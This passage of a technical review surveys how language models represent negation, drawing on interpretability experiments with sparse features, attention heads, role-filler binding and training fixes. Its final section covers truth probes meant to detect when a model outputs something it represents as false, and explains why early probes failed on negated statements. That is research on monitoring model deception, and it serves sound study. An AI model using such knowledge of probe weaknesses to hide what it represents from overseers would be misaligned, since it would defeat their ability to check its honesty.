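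The negation signal is also much clearer in Gemma than elsewhere. In Qwen3.5-9B, subtracting it at layer 24 raised the share of original answers only from 1.1% to 11.6%. In Llama, the share barely changed when the signal was subtracted at that layer (19.6% and 19.7%). Layer 24 may be too late for Llama, because an intervention at layer 14 that continued while the model wrote its answer closed 21% of the gap. The same kind of intervention on Qwen, at layer 16, closed only 5%.

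### From "not Y" to a particular word

After the middle layers, the MLPs do much of the work of choosing a word. Zhou and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out which features they use. For each prompt, they took the direction

$$d = W_U(\text{dog}) - W_U(\text{frog}),$$

where $W_U(t)$ is the vector that the model's final step uses to score token $t$. A component that adds a vector along $d$ favours "dog" over "frog". They looked for MLPs in Llama-3.1-8B that did this more on the negated prompt than on the affirmative one, and more than when they blocked attention. Most of these MLPs were in layers 17 to 25. They then broke down each MLP's output with a published dictionary, ranked the features in the same way, and used the logit lens to see which tokens the top features promote.

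They checked about 50 features by hand for each of roughly 20 prompts. For 8 of the prompts, they found features that promote a suitable answer, 13 interpretable features in all. For the other prompts, either they couldn't interpret the features or the whole effect came from the part of the MLP output that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

| Prompt asks for things that are | Tokens that the feature promotes |
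|---|---|
| not gases at room temperature | metal, silver, metallic |
| not in Asia | England, London, USA, Paris, UK |
| not biodegradable | plastic, trash, litter, cleanup, plastics |
| not open source (operating systems) | Win, Windows, .exe |

None of these features seems to represent "not gas" or "not in Asia". The one that promotes "metal" looks like an ordinary feature for metals, and we expect it to be active in an affirmative sentence about a silver spoon. It still meets this reference's definition of a negation feature on the prompts about gases, because it is more active after "not" than after "indeed".

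The search was very unlikely to find a feature for "not gas". If the model builds such a vector, it should be in the attention outputs around layer 14, but Zhou and colleagues applied the dictionaries to MLP outputs several layers later, where the model is already selecting words to output. For the same reason, their results don't contradict those of Tariq and colleagues, who found features in layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B that respond to many kinds of negation. A model could have general negation features in earlier layers and features for particular answers in later ones.

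Yoon and colleagues studied individual heads and neurons instead of sparse features, and reached a less flattering account of how the model picks its answer. Taking only cases in which Gemma 3-12B successfully changed its answer, they found three changes after the negation signal:

- Some heads retrieve less of the original answer. One head in layer 31 normally directs 36.3% of its attention to words like "Spain", from which the model can retrieve "Madrid". Under negation, this falls to 8.6%.
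- Other heads pay more attention to words like "the capital of" and promote the category in general. For a question about colour, one of them promotes "color", "colour" and "pigment".
- A small set of MLP neurons promotes particular members of the category, such as "Paris".

The workshop study also reports the first of these changes: in later layers, its models paid less attention to the subject of the question.

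The neurons tend to favour the same members of the category whatever the original answer was. The model weakens "Madrid" and strengthens a stock alternative, so it doesn't seem to work out which cities remain once Madrid is excluded. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with accounts of human understanding in which people retrieve the original answer first and use it to decide what to rule out.

This method can work, but it can also fail. In a toy example, "not" takes 5 points off whichever answer the model retrieves and adds 3 points to "Paris", the stock alternative for cities.

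| Country | Scores without "not" | Scores with "not" | Answer with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Madrid 10, Paris 4, Rome 4 | Madrid 5, Paris 7, Rome 4 | Paris (right) |
| Spain, if the model is more certain | Madrid 14, Paris 4, Rome 4 | Madrid 9, Paris 7, Rome 4 | Madrid (wrong) |
| France | Paris 10, Madrid 4, Rome 4 | Paris 8, Madrid 4, Rome 4 | Paris (wrong) |

Both errors match the patterns in the benchmark results described earlier.

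The interventions support this account, though the components' roles are less distinct than it suggests. Yoon and colleagues reset 256 neurons to their values on the original question, which closed 24.7% of the gap between the negated and original questions. Resetting randomly chosen neurons closed 0.1%. Resetting five heads closed 21.4%, against 2.1% for random heads, and resetting the heads and neurons together closed 35.2%. Most of the effect of "not" therefore lies outside these heads and neurons or depends on many weaker contributions.

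When Yoon and colleagues doubled the change that negation causes in the 256 neurons, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.3, making it about 4,000 times less likely, and that of the alternative fell by 1.1. So the neurons that supposedly promote an alternative also do a lot of suppressing. Switching off one of the category heads made the original answer, "Madrid", more likely. Since Madrid is a city, that head must do more than promote cities.

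### Why the original answer survives

The two studies explain wrong answers differently. Zhou and colleagues attribute them to attention heads in later layers, which they call shortcut heads. These heads respond to familiar associations, such as "amphibian" with "frog", and restore the answer that "not" should have ruled out. When they blocked attention from some layer onwards, all six models became more accurate on the negated prompts.

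| Model | Normal accuracy | With late attention blocked | Blocked from layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

These gains are somewhat optimistic because the table reports results for each model's best starting layer, selected on the same prompts used to measure the gains. Even so, blocking late attention removed only 18–38% of the errors. Shortcut heads can't fully explain the errors unless some are in earlier layers, among the heads that also carry the negation.

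Zhou and colleagues traced the preference for affirmative answers to pretraining. They tested versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points and found that accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early on, then partly recovered and levelled off. The model was already sensitive to negation early in training. It seems to learn that "amphibian" goes with "frog" before it learns to override that association when the prompt contains "not".

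Yoon and colleagues think the correction itself is too weak. When Gemma 3-12B repeated its original answer, the head in layer 31 still reduced its attention to words like "Spain", but only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Doubling the change in the 256 neurons reduced the repetition rate in a set of such cases from 100% to 58.6%.

These may partly be two descriptions of the same thing. A head that looks at "Spain" and retrieves "Madrid" is useful when the question is affirmative. If it keeps doing this after "not", it could be called either a shortcut that competes with the negation or a retrieval head that the negation did not suppress. Under either description, blocking the head should help.

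But the predictions differ on how much it should help. When Yoon and colleagues took five such heads and removed what they retrieve from words like "Spain", the repetition rate fell only to 94.9% in Gemma 3-12B and 97.2% in Llama. Blocking all late attention, as Zhou and colleagues did, had a larger effect, but it also disables many other heads. Yoon and colleagues also estimated how strongly their selected heads supported the original answer. This support was lower in the failed cases in all four models, though the difference was clearly more than noise only in Gemma 3-4B. The link between confidence and repetition is real, but it is not yet clear where in the model the confident answer gets its extra support.

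Differences between the tasks could also explain some of the disagreement. "Amphibian" appears in the prompt and names a class with well-known alternatives, whereas "What is not the capital of Spain?" requires the model to retrieve "Madrid" before excluding it, and Madrid has no obvious opposite. A model might construct alternatives for "not an amphibian" but fall back on a stock answer for capitals. Zhou and colleagues also used models without instruction training, while Yoon and colleagues studied only models with it. Applying one study's measurements to the other's prompts would show how much of the disagreement these differences explain.

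Studies of forbidden topics also suggest that a model keeps representing what it is supposed to avoid. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), a concept the model had to suppress was harder to recover from its activations than one mentioned normally, but much easier than one that was absent. In *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), early layers tended to suppress a forbidden concept, and a few attention heads accounted for its return. These heads resemble the late heads that Zhou and colleagues describe, though avoiding a word is a different task from finding an animal that isn't an amphibian.

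Yoon and colleagues' training remedy, which demands a larger correction for more confident answers, amplifies the model's existing response to "not". Let $\ell(x)$ be the model's logits for the first token of the answer to the original question, and $\ell(x_{neg})$ its logits for the negated one. The training target is

$$\ell(x) + \beta\,[\ell(x_{neg}) - \ell(x)], \qquad \beta \ge 1.$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ leaves the model's behavior unchanged. The method picks the smallest $\beta$, up to 20, at which another token outscores the original answer by as much as the original answer outscored the second-ranked token on the original question.

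Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 without "not", a lead of 4 points, and "Madrid" scores 8 and "Paris" 7 with it. Multiplying the change in each score by $\beta$ gives $10 - 2\beta$ for "Madrid" and $6 + \beta$ for "Paris", so "Paris" leads by 4 when $\beta = 8/3$. A second part of the objective penalises changes to the model's answers without "not".

This method kept answers in the right category, which simpler forms of suppression didn't. Yoon and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which just lowers the probability of the original answer. It eliminated nearly all repetition on the kind of questions used for training, but only 54% of the changed answers were in the right category, compared with 99.9% for their method. Lowering the probability of "Madrid" is evidently not enough to make a model name another city. The success of the amplified correction is some evidence that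 models already have a usable response to "not", although training could also have created new ways to answer these questions.

### Is "solid" the negation of "gas"?

"Solid" is a correct answer to a prompt asking for one thing that isn't a gas. Even a model that represented "not gas" perfectly would have to choose one. The important distinction is between choosing from everything that isn't a gas and replacing "not gas" with "solid" before choosing.

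The 80% figure doesn't settle this, because Zhou and colleagues told the judging model to count "properties or categories logically incompatible with" Y as evidence for "not Y". This instruction covers contraries such as "solid" and "America", as well as tokens closer to a real contradictory, such as "inland" for "not located near the ocean".

Zhou and colleagues took this measurement at the last token, where information about X has also arrived. Most familiar materials that aren't gases are solids, so "solid" may already be the chosen answer at that point. At Y itself, they showed only that one can detect "not". If the activation at "gas" already promoted "solid" before attention moved information to the last token, that would be stronger evidence of a vector for the whole phrase.

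A better test would keep the category fixed and change what the prompt excludes. Zhou and colleagues' examples come from different categories, so they can't distinguish a model that adjusts to Y from one that has a stock alternative for each category. With three states of matter, the possibilities come apart:

| Excluded | Model works out what is left | Model has memorised opposites | Model has a stock alternative |
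|---|---|---|---|
| gas | solid and liquid | solid | solid |
| liquid | solid and gas | solid | solid |
| solid | liquid and gas | liquid | solid |

Excluding "solid" would show whether the model relies on a stock alternative. Telling the other two explanations apart requires checking whether both remaining states become more likely, or asking a further question. For example, a model told that a sample isn't a gas should accept that it might be a liquid, but a model that had replaced "not gas" with "solid" would reject this.

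The results of Yoon and colleagues already favour the stock alternative for capitals and similar categories. They found a small set of directions in activation space that control which member of a category the model prefers. Negation tended to push along the same direction for every question in a category, towards the answer the model gave most often under negation. The neurons that contribute most to the alternative also vary with the type of question. Yoon and colleagues picked the top 256 for each type, and on average only 21.5% of these were among the top 256 overall. In these models, a fairly general signal for "not" leads to alternatives that depend heavily on the kind of thing the question asks for.

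## Whether a limited set of features can express "not P" for every P

If a model had one feature for each concept and another for its negation, 10,000 concepts would need 20,000 features. That is far fewer than the 34 million in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained.

The number grows quickly if each combination of concepts needs its own feature too. With 10,000 concepts there are about 50 million pairs, and each pair has four versions, because either concept can be negated:

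$$4 \times \frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} = 199{,}980{,}000.$$

That is about 200 million features for pairs alone. For triples it would be about 1.3 trillion.

But a model doesn't need a feature for every pair, because it can represent "hot and not salty" by turning on a feature for "hot" and another for "not salty", both of which are among the original 20,000. It could even use far fewer features, since 28 that are either on or off have 268 million possible settings, enough to give each of the 200 million pairs its own. Nobody could interpret such a code, though, because no single feature would stand for anything recognisable. The difficulty is covering every "not P" with a limited set of features that each keep a meaning of their own.

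A stronger objection to having a feature for each whole statement is that there are too many statements. A thousand things and a thousand properties make a million simple statements, such as "the door is open", and a million negations. Many of these appear nowhere in a model's training text, so the model can't have learned a feature for each. It needs some way to build "the window is not open" out of parts.

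### What a list of active features leaves out

The reason to doubt that sparse features can do this is an argument about structure:

- A list of active features records which features are on and how strongly, but not how they fit together.
- The meaning of a proposition depends on how its parts fit together.
- Two different propositions can therefore produce the same list, so the list doesn't determine which one the model represents.

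Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about the concepts "kill" and "humans". A model in which both are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Chalmers wants researchers to be able to log a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes to propositions, but he thinks sparse autoencoders are better suited to logging concepts.

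His example is one of the easier cases. A single negation feature that is on for "Don't kill humans" and off for "Kill humans" would distinguish the two sentences, and dictionaries seem to contain such features. The harder cases have several concepts, only some of which are negated.

The argument also assumes that features stand for parts of propositions, since a feature that stood for a whole proposition would determine it without further structure. Chalmers allows that some features may represent whole propositions, and mentions one that reportedly represents some code being unsafe. But he rules out that every proposition has its own feature. He thinks it more plausible that a model combines its representations of "Australia" and "hot" into one of "Australia is hot", and that researchers will need additional methods to detect which concepts go together.

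Knowing which proposition a model represents doesn't tell us the model's attitude to it. The model might treat "The soup is not hot" as true, try to make it true, or suppose it for the sake of argument. A feature for "supposing" would have to attach to the right proposition, just as "not" has to attach to the right concept.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related case against neural networks as models of the mind in 1988. They argued that thought is systematic. For example, people who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". This is easy to explain if both thoughts are arrangements of the same parts, but it would be a coincidence if each thought had its own unit. Similarly, a person who understands "the window is open" and knows how to deny things can understand "the window is not open" without learning it separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that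 a neural network could only achieve this by implementing a system of symbols.

### The door and the window

Consider "The door is open and the window is not" and its reverse, "The window is open and the door is not". As with the soup that was hot and not salty, adding up a vector for each part gives both sentences the same summary:

$$v_{door} + v_{open} + v_{window} + v_{not}.$$

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in *From superposition to sparse codes*. Adding the features of a blue triangle and a red square gives the same sum as adding those of a blue square and a red triangle. They found that an image model's representation of an elephant and a pink ball together was close to the sum of its representations of each alone. If colours and objects also add up in this way, a pink elephant and a plain ball would produce much the same sum.

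A transformer has a separate vector at each token, however, and information only travels from earlier tokens to later ones. When the model processes "open" in the first sentence, it hasn't yet reached "window" or "not". In the simplest case, the active features at two of the tokens would be:

| Sentence | At "open" | At the final "not" |
|---|---|---|
| The door is open and the window is not | door, open | window, not |
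| The window is open and the door is not | window, open | door, not |

A dictionary applied at each token can therefore distinguish the sentences. If someone then asks whether the window is open, an attention head can attend to the right token without a summary of the whole sentence.

This separation is fragile. The second clause leaves out "open", so the model has to retrieve it from the first clause to determine what "not" applies to. If attention also copies "door", the vector at "not" will contain all four parts in both sentences.

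Labels could help. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who found that the vectors for things that belong together, such as a person and the country they live in, share values in a particular part of the activation space. Suppose a model adds a label $t_1$ to each word in the first clause and $t_2$ to each word in the second. It can then match "window" with "not" while they are at separate tokens. But if it adds all the labelled vectors into one summary, it gets

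$$v_{door} + v_{open} + v_{window} + v_{not} + 2t_1 + 2t_2$$

for both sentences. Adding a label to a word isn't enough to keep them together once everything is in one sum.

Models form summaries that keep track of who did what. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, took the vector at the full stop in seven open language models and trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding sentence from it. For simple sentences such as "The captain helped the baker", the network recovered every test sentence exactly, at every layer they tried. For more complex sentences, some with two clauses, it usually recovered more than half of them word for word. An unordered sum would not have allowed this, because it can't distinguish the captain helping the baker from the baker helping the captain.

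None of these sentences tested which clause a "not" belonged to. The Llama and Qwen features that Nguyen and colleagues found are also often active at the full stop. If such a feature is equally active at the end of both door-and-window sentences, it indicates only that there was a negation somewhere in the sentence.

### Ways to encode "not P" as a vector

Whether a single vector can do better depends on how the model encodes negation. The table lists the main candidates and whether each passes the four earlier tests. It assumes that the model adds everything into one vector and that later layers only read off its parts. Here $v_P$ is the vector for P.

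| Encoding of "not P" | Formula | General | Binding | Reversal | Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated feature | $u_P$ | no | only inside the unit | only if learned | only if learned |
| Sign reversal | $-v_P$ | yes | no | no | yes |
| Addition | $v_{not} + v_P$ | yes | no | no | no |
| Familiar alternatives | $\sum_Q w_Q\,v_Q$ | no | no | no | no |
| Removing P's direction | $x - (x \cdot p)\,p$ | yes | no | no | no |
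| Binding to a role | $f_P \otimes r_{denied}$ | yes | yes | no | yes |

A dedicated feature for "not P" has a vector $u_P$ with no fixed relation to $v_P$, the vector for P, so the model must learn each $u_P$ separately, along with everything that follows from "not P". Binding the negation to the right object is easy only if the feature includes that object. A feature for "the window is not open" is unambiguous, but a model would need millions of such features. It would need fewer features like "not open", but in a sentence about a door and a window, that feature could apply to either one.

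Sign reversal needs no new vectors. It works for any P, and reversing twice restores the original, since $-(-v_P) = v_P$. It also leaves zero free to mean that P hasn't come up. But it fails badly on the door and the window:

$$v_{door} + v_{open} + v_{window} - v_{open} = v_{door} + v_{window}.$$

The two mentions of "open" cancel, so the vector no longer contains information about whether anything is open. An ordinary sparse dictionary would also need a separate feature for each $-v_P$, bringing the total back to 20,000. Signed features would make these extra features unnecessary.

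If "not P" is represented as $v_{not} + v_P$, 10,000 concepts and their negations need only 10,001 vectors. However, the sum doesn't record which concept "not" applies to. A double negation also becomes $2v_{not} + v_P$ instead of $v_P$, the same problem that arises from steering twice.

Replacing P with alternatives would turn "not a gas" into "solid", perhaps with some weight on "liquid". Zhou and colleagues' negated representations may be of this kind. Kruszewski and colleagues argued in 2016 that negation in conversation often works like this, because people who hear "This is not a dog" think of other animals it might be, not of everything that isn't a dog. They may be right about how people use "not", but replacement doesn't help with "doesn't have a receipt", which has no obvious alternatives. Also, if adding vectors means "and", the sum of "solid" and "liquid" would mean that something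 is both, whereas "not a gas" means that it could be either.

Dominic Widdows proposed another approach in 2003 for searching documents. To exclude a topic, he removed the part of the query vector that points in that topic's direction. If $p$ is a vector of length one for the unwanted topic, the query $x$ becomes $x - (x \cdot p)\,p$. This makes sense for search because the user wants documents that never mention the topic.

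Removing a feature's component from a representation loses too much information to encode denial. Suppose that food and heat have perpendicular directions, and "the soup is hot" is represented as $3d_{food} + 4d_{heat}$. Removing the heat component leaves $3d_{food}$, which is also what we would expect for a soup whose temperature nobody mentioned. Removing heat again changes nothing, so a double negation doesn't restore the original representation.

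One can instead define "not P" as the region of all vectors perpendicular to P. In theory, this works much better. If the region for kumquats lies inside the region for fruit, everything perpendicular to fruit is also perpendicular to kumquats, so "not fruit" implies "not a kumquat", as negation requires. Taking the perpendicular region twice also returns the original region. But in a space with 4,000 dimensions, the region perpendicular to one direction has 3,999 dimensions, and a model would have to represent all of it with a single vector at each token. Another problem is that a vector halfway between P and its perpendicular region belongs to neither, although exactly one of P and "not P" should hold.

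### Binding by multiplication

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way to keep parts together in 1990. It divides a structure into fillers, which are its contents, and roles, which are the places they occupy. Each filler and each role has a vector. To bind them, one takes their tensor product, a table in which every entry of the filler is multiplied by every entry of the role. Adding up these tables then represents the whole structure:

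$$E = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i.$$

For the door and the window, let the fillers be $f_{door} = (1, 0)$ and $f_{window} = (0, 1)$. Let the roles be "open", with $r_{open} = (1, 0)$, and "not open", with $r_{not\,open} = (0, 1)$. The first sentence is

$$f_{door} \otimes r_{open} + f_{window} \otimes r_{not\,open} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its reverse is

$$f_{window} \otimes r_{open} + f_{door} \otimes r_{not\,open} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

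The rows stand for the door and the window, and the columns for "open" and "not open". To find out what isn't open, we multiply the matrix by $r_{not\,open}$. This gives $(0, 1)$, the window, for the first sentence and $(1, 0)$, the door, for the second. This can work exactly even if the roles aren't perpendicular, as long as none is a linear combination of the others.

In a real model the roles would have to be more general, such as "subject of the first clause" or "denied predicate of the second clause". The same roles can then take any filler, including one that has never appeared in a particular role before.

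Roles also let us treat negation as an operation. Suppose every predicate can fill an "affirmed" or "denied" role. Negating a predicate then means switching it from one role to the other. The same switch works for any predicate, and doing it twice restores the original.

The reversal test remains a problem, even with roles. Klindt and colleagues quote Smolensky's definition of a representation in which "and" is addition, so that the vector for "A and B" is the sum of the vectors for A and B. Suppose a kumquat is a fruit with some further properties, so that $v_{kumquat} = v_{fruit} + v_k$. Sign reversal and swapping roles are both linear operations. For any linear operation $N$,

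$$N(v_{fruit} + v_k) = N(v_{fruit}) + N(v_k).$$

The left-hand side is supposed to mean "not a kumquat", but the right-hand side means "not a fruit, and without the further properties of a kumquat". This would imply that someone who hasn't eaten a kumquat hasn't eaten fruit. In logic, negating "A and B" gives "not A *or* not B", while a linear operation keeps the plus sign, which represents "and".

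The same thing happens with "It is not true that the door is open and the window is not". Swapping both roles gives "The door is not open and the window is", but the original sentence is also true if both are open or both are shut. A model with this kind of encoding would need a nonlinear step, perhaps in its MLPs, to draw the right conclusions.

### Evidence that models bind words to roles

McCoy and colleagues tested whether ordinary neural networks, which nobody designed to use tensor products, end up with something similar. They chose a set of fillers and roles for each task and looked for vectors that would make the equation

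$$E = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

match the network's own activations as closely as possible. The matrix $W$ allows the network to stretch, rotate and compress the table of products. They then replaced the real activations with the equation's output and checked whether the network still gave the right answers.

Their most extensive experiments used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The six tasks included arithmetic, predicting the output of short programs, and turning active sentences into passive ones. They replaced the activations in every layer for every token of the input, except for text that was the same in all examples. With the best set of roles, accuracy on each task was within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's accuracy.

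Editing a single binding usually had the expected effect. For example, one edit to "The economists stopped the polite tourists" subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, 90.3% had the intended result on average.

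These results don't yet show that the model combines fillers and roles systematically. It might have separate, unrelated vectors for "polite describing the subject" and "polite describing the object", and the equation could have learned each of them. The same possibility arises for negation, where every negated concept might have its own feature.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether the equation generalises by leaving certain pairs out of the examples used to fit it. In small networks that manipulated lists of letters, for instance, none of those examples had C in third place. If the network had an unrelated vector for each letter in each place, the missing vectors would be unpredictable, and nothing would work better than matching the leftover letters to the leftover places at random, which for three missing pairs succeeds one time in six. The equation did much better than this for nearly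 all the networks and tasks, including five of the six GPT-OSS tasks (all but arithmetic). As a check, they built networks with and without systematic binding, and the equation generalised only for those that had it.

This is good evidence that the models don't rely only on a separate feature for each combination. But the pairs were missing only from the equation's examples, not from the language model's training. Earlier studies found that neural networks often struggle with familiar words in unfamiliar positions, such as "hedgehog" as an object when it appeared only as a subject in training. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may build systematic representations only for combinations that appeared in their training. If so, a model could represent "not P" systematically for every P that is often negated in its training text, and still fail for others.

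The type of role also matters for negation. At the full stop, roles based on word order, counting from both ends of the sentence, gave the best match, and roles based on grammatical structure did worse. But word order alone doesn't settle what a negation applies to, since "Everybody didn't leave" can mean either that nobody left or that not everybody did. In the GPT-OSS tasks, by contrast, roles designed around the structure of each task worked best.

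Some of the structure is also spread over several tokens. When the researchers changed which word filled a role, editing only the vectors at that word worked nearly as well as editing those at other tokens too. Moving a word to a different role worked much less well unless they also edited the vectors at other tokens. Someone who reads a dictionary's features one token at a time could therefore miss part of how a sentence fits together.

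The binding is also imprecise. For complex sentences in GPT-OSS's middle layer, the network that reconstructed sentences from the full stop was right 71% of the time when given the model's real activations and 96% when given the equation's cleaner version of them. McCoy and colleagues therefore argue that neural networks approximate a system of symbols without fully implementing one. This view falls between Fodor and Pylyshyn's and that of researchers who think neural networks make symbols unnecessary.

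One of the GPT-OSS tasks involved negation, with premises such as "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters" from which the model had to draw conclusions. This was the model's worst task, with an accuracy of 76%, and the equation nearly matched that. But the overall score includes premises without negation, so it doesn't show how well the equation captures "no" or "not".

### Sparse features built from roles and fillers

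If activations have this structure, it should be possible to work out which sparse features a dictionary would contain. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) derive an autoencoder in which each feature stands for one filler in one role. McCoy also led the study of GPT-OSS, so the two papers are not independent.

The derivation starts by inverting the equation to recover an approximate table $E$ from the model's activation. A vector $u_j$ then extracts whatever fills role $j$, and comparing the result with a particular filler $f_*$ gives the feature's score:

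$$s = f_*^\top E\,u_j.$$

The autoencoder then applies the usual ReLU to this score. In the door-and-window example, $u_j$ is $r_{not\,open}$. The score for "window" in the role "not open" is 1 for the first sentence and 0 for its reverse, so a feature with this score would distinguish the two sentences.

Zhang and McCoy tested the idea on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. These make 29,645 sentences, but the autoencoder needs only 159 features: 77 for subjects, 77 for objects and five for verbs. They built such autoencoders for three language models, using the last-layer vector at the full stop, and for three models that produce a single vector for a whole text. They compared these with Top-K autoencoders trained in the usual way.

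The table shows the results for the language models. "Variance" is the share of the activations' variation that the autoencoder reconstructs. "Quality" is the probability that a feature is more active on a sentence with its word in its role than on a sentence without it, so chance is 50%.

| Model | Top-K variance | Top-K quality | Constructed variance | Constructed quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
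| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 94.1% | 99.3% | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 98.4% | 94.0% | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 97.9% | 98.5% | 99.9% |

The constructed features score high on quality partly because they come from the same labels that define quality. Top-K features were learned without those labels, and the researchers matched each one to a label afterwards.

The variance figures also overstate how much roles and fillers explain, because the constructed autoencoder receives the model's activation as its input and can adjust 159 feature strengths to reproduce it. The underlying equation uses only the subject, verb and object, so the 64–74% of variance it explains on its own in the three language models is a better measure of how well the theory fits.

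As in the study of GPT-OSS, Zhang and McCoy left out some combinations when fitting the equation, such as "professor" as the subject or "engineer" as the object. For the three models that produce one vector per text, the equation accounted for 95.1% of the variance in sentences with these combinations, compared with 97.3% in other new sentences. They did not repeat this test for the language models.

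The argument about structure can be met with features like these, at least for simple sentences. "Actor as subject", "see as verb" and "chef as object" determine the sentence in any order. The number of features needed is the number of words times the number of roles, not the number of possible sentences. With 10,000 words and 20 roles, that would be 200,000 features, well within the range of existing feature dictionaries.

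The number of roles could become a problem when negations are nested. In "It is not true that the cook who didn't salt the soup left", one negation is inside a clause about the cook and the other applies to the whole sentence. Each further level of nesting needs more roles, or roles built from other roles. Tensor products allow this, but neither study tested it.

Zhang and McCoy's experiments don't cover negation. One set uses lists of numbers and the other uses only affirmative sentences. Adding "not" to some of those sentences wouldn't be enough, because a sentence with only one clause leaves no doubt about which clause is negated. A useful test would include two-clause sentences such as "The actor will see the chef and the pilot will not help the judge", along with versions in which the other clause is negated instead. The researchers could fit the equation without any examples in which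 "help" is negated, then check whether it predicts the model's activations for those examples.

### Can later layers supply the missing structure?

A defender of sparse features might reply that later layers could supply the structure, so the features don't have to contain it. For example, a model could represent "not a kumquat" as a simple sum of "not" and "kumquat", and its later layers could treat that sum correctly. McCoy and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how later layers process the structure they found.

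This reply works for some of the tests. The vector $v_{not} + v_{kumquat}$ does not have to lead to the inference "not a fruit". Later layers could learn different inferences from "kumquat" when "not" is also present, and could learn to treat $2v_{not} + v_P$ like $v_P$. A limited set of features could then help represent any negation, with the rest of the model determining what follows from it.

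A limited set of features can't bind "not" to a particular claim within a single vector. If "The door is open and the window is not" and "The window is open and the door is not" produce the same feature values, any calculation that uses only those values will give the same result for both. To tell the sentences apart, later layers need information from other tokens, or information in the activation vector that the dictionary fails to capture.

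Adding interactions between features doesn't avoid this problem. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, suggests that a network's activations encode how concepts combine as well as which ones are present. For example, "surprise" means something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis". He trained an autoencoder together with a component that includes products of pairs of feature activations, $f_i f_j$. Its reconstruction error was 41.3% lower than that of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. But in an earlier version, trained in stages, 95.5% of the added component's correction came from its linear part and only 4.5% from the products. The experiments also covered only one layer of one 3-billion-parameter model, so they are weak evidence that much of the missing structure lies in interactions.

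Even if interactions are important, these products can't be used to determine whether "not" applies to the door or the window. When the features for "door", "window", "open" and "not" have the same activations in both sentences, their products are the same too. For example, "not" times "window" is as large in the sentence where the window is open as in the one where it isn't.

The feature-based account can rely on later layers to express negation if it treats features only as the vocabulary a model computes with, because a vocabulary doesn't need to include the rules for combining its words. But researchers could then no longer read what a model represents from a list of active features, which Chalmers would need to do for his log. They would also have to know at which tokens the features were active, how attention combined them, and what the later layers did with the result, so most of the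 explanation of negation would be about the computation rather than the dictionary of features.

Researchers could test whether a particular dictionary loses information about which clause "not" belongs to by repeating the earlier comparison of probes on original activations and on reconstructions. They would take the activations at the full stop and train the probes to identify which of two things isn't open.

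## Truth and polarity in negated statements

A model that represents truth along the same direction for affirmative and negated statements has at least one general way to handle negation and does not need a separate feature for each "not P". Researchers have searched for such a direction mainly to detect when a model outputs something it represents as false, and their first attempts failed on negated statements.

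### Why the first truth probes failed on "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell recorded a model's activations on true and false statements and trained a small neural network to tell them apart. This truth probe was accurate, but its training statements were all affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested it on statements with "not" inserted, and it failed. The probe had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative statements but not in negated ones. An unsupervised method by Collin Burns and colleagues also failed to generalise in basic ways. The model was LLaMA 30B, according to the forum summary *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

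*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) suggested that a probe that seems to detect truth might instead track the probability of the text. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, much as BERT completed "Birds cannot" with "fly". Truth and the probability of the text had a correlation of +0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for the negated versions. A probe that tracked probability would therefore seem to detect truth in the affirmative statements but would tend to get the negated ones backwards. So would a probe that tracked what the paper calls "close association", because "Paris" and "France" belong together in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

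They also plotted the activations at the full stop, where LLaMA-2-13B seems to store information about the truth of the whole sentence. In early layers, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite to the direction from false to true negated statements. The two directions were roughly perpendicular in later layers, and later still they were the same.

### Two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation for statement $j$ in dataset $i$ as

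$$\hat{a}_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\,t_G + \tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P.$$

Here $\tau$ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and $p$ is its polarity, +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a polarity-sensitive truth direction. $\mu_i$ is the average activation in the dataset. Affirmative and negated statements are in separate datasets, so $\mu_i$ absorbs any difference that comes only from the presence of "not".

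The product $\tau p$ has a simple meaning, which appears when we write out the four cases. Let P be the affirmative statement inside each sentence:

| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | true |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 | false |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | true |
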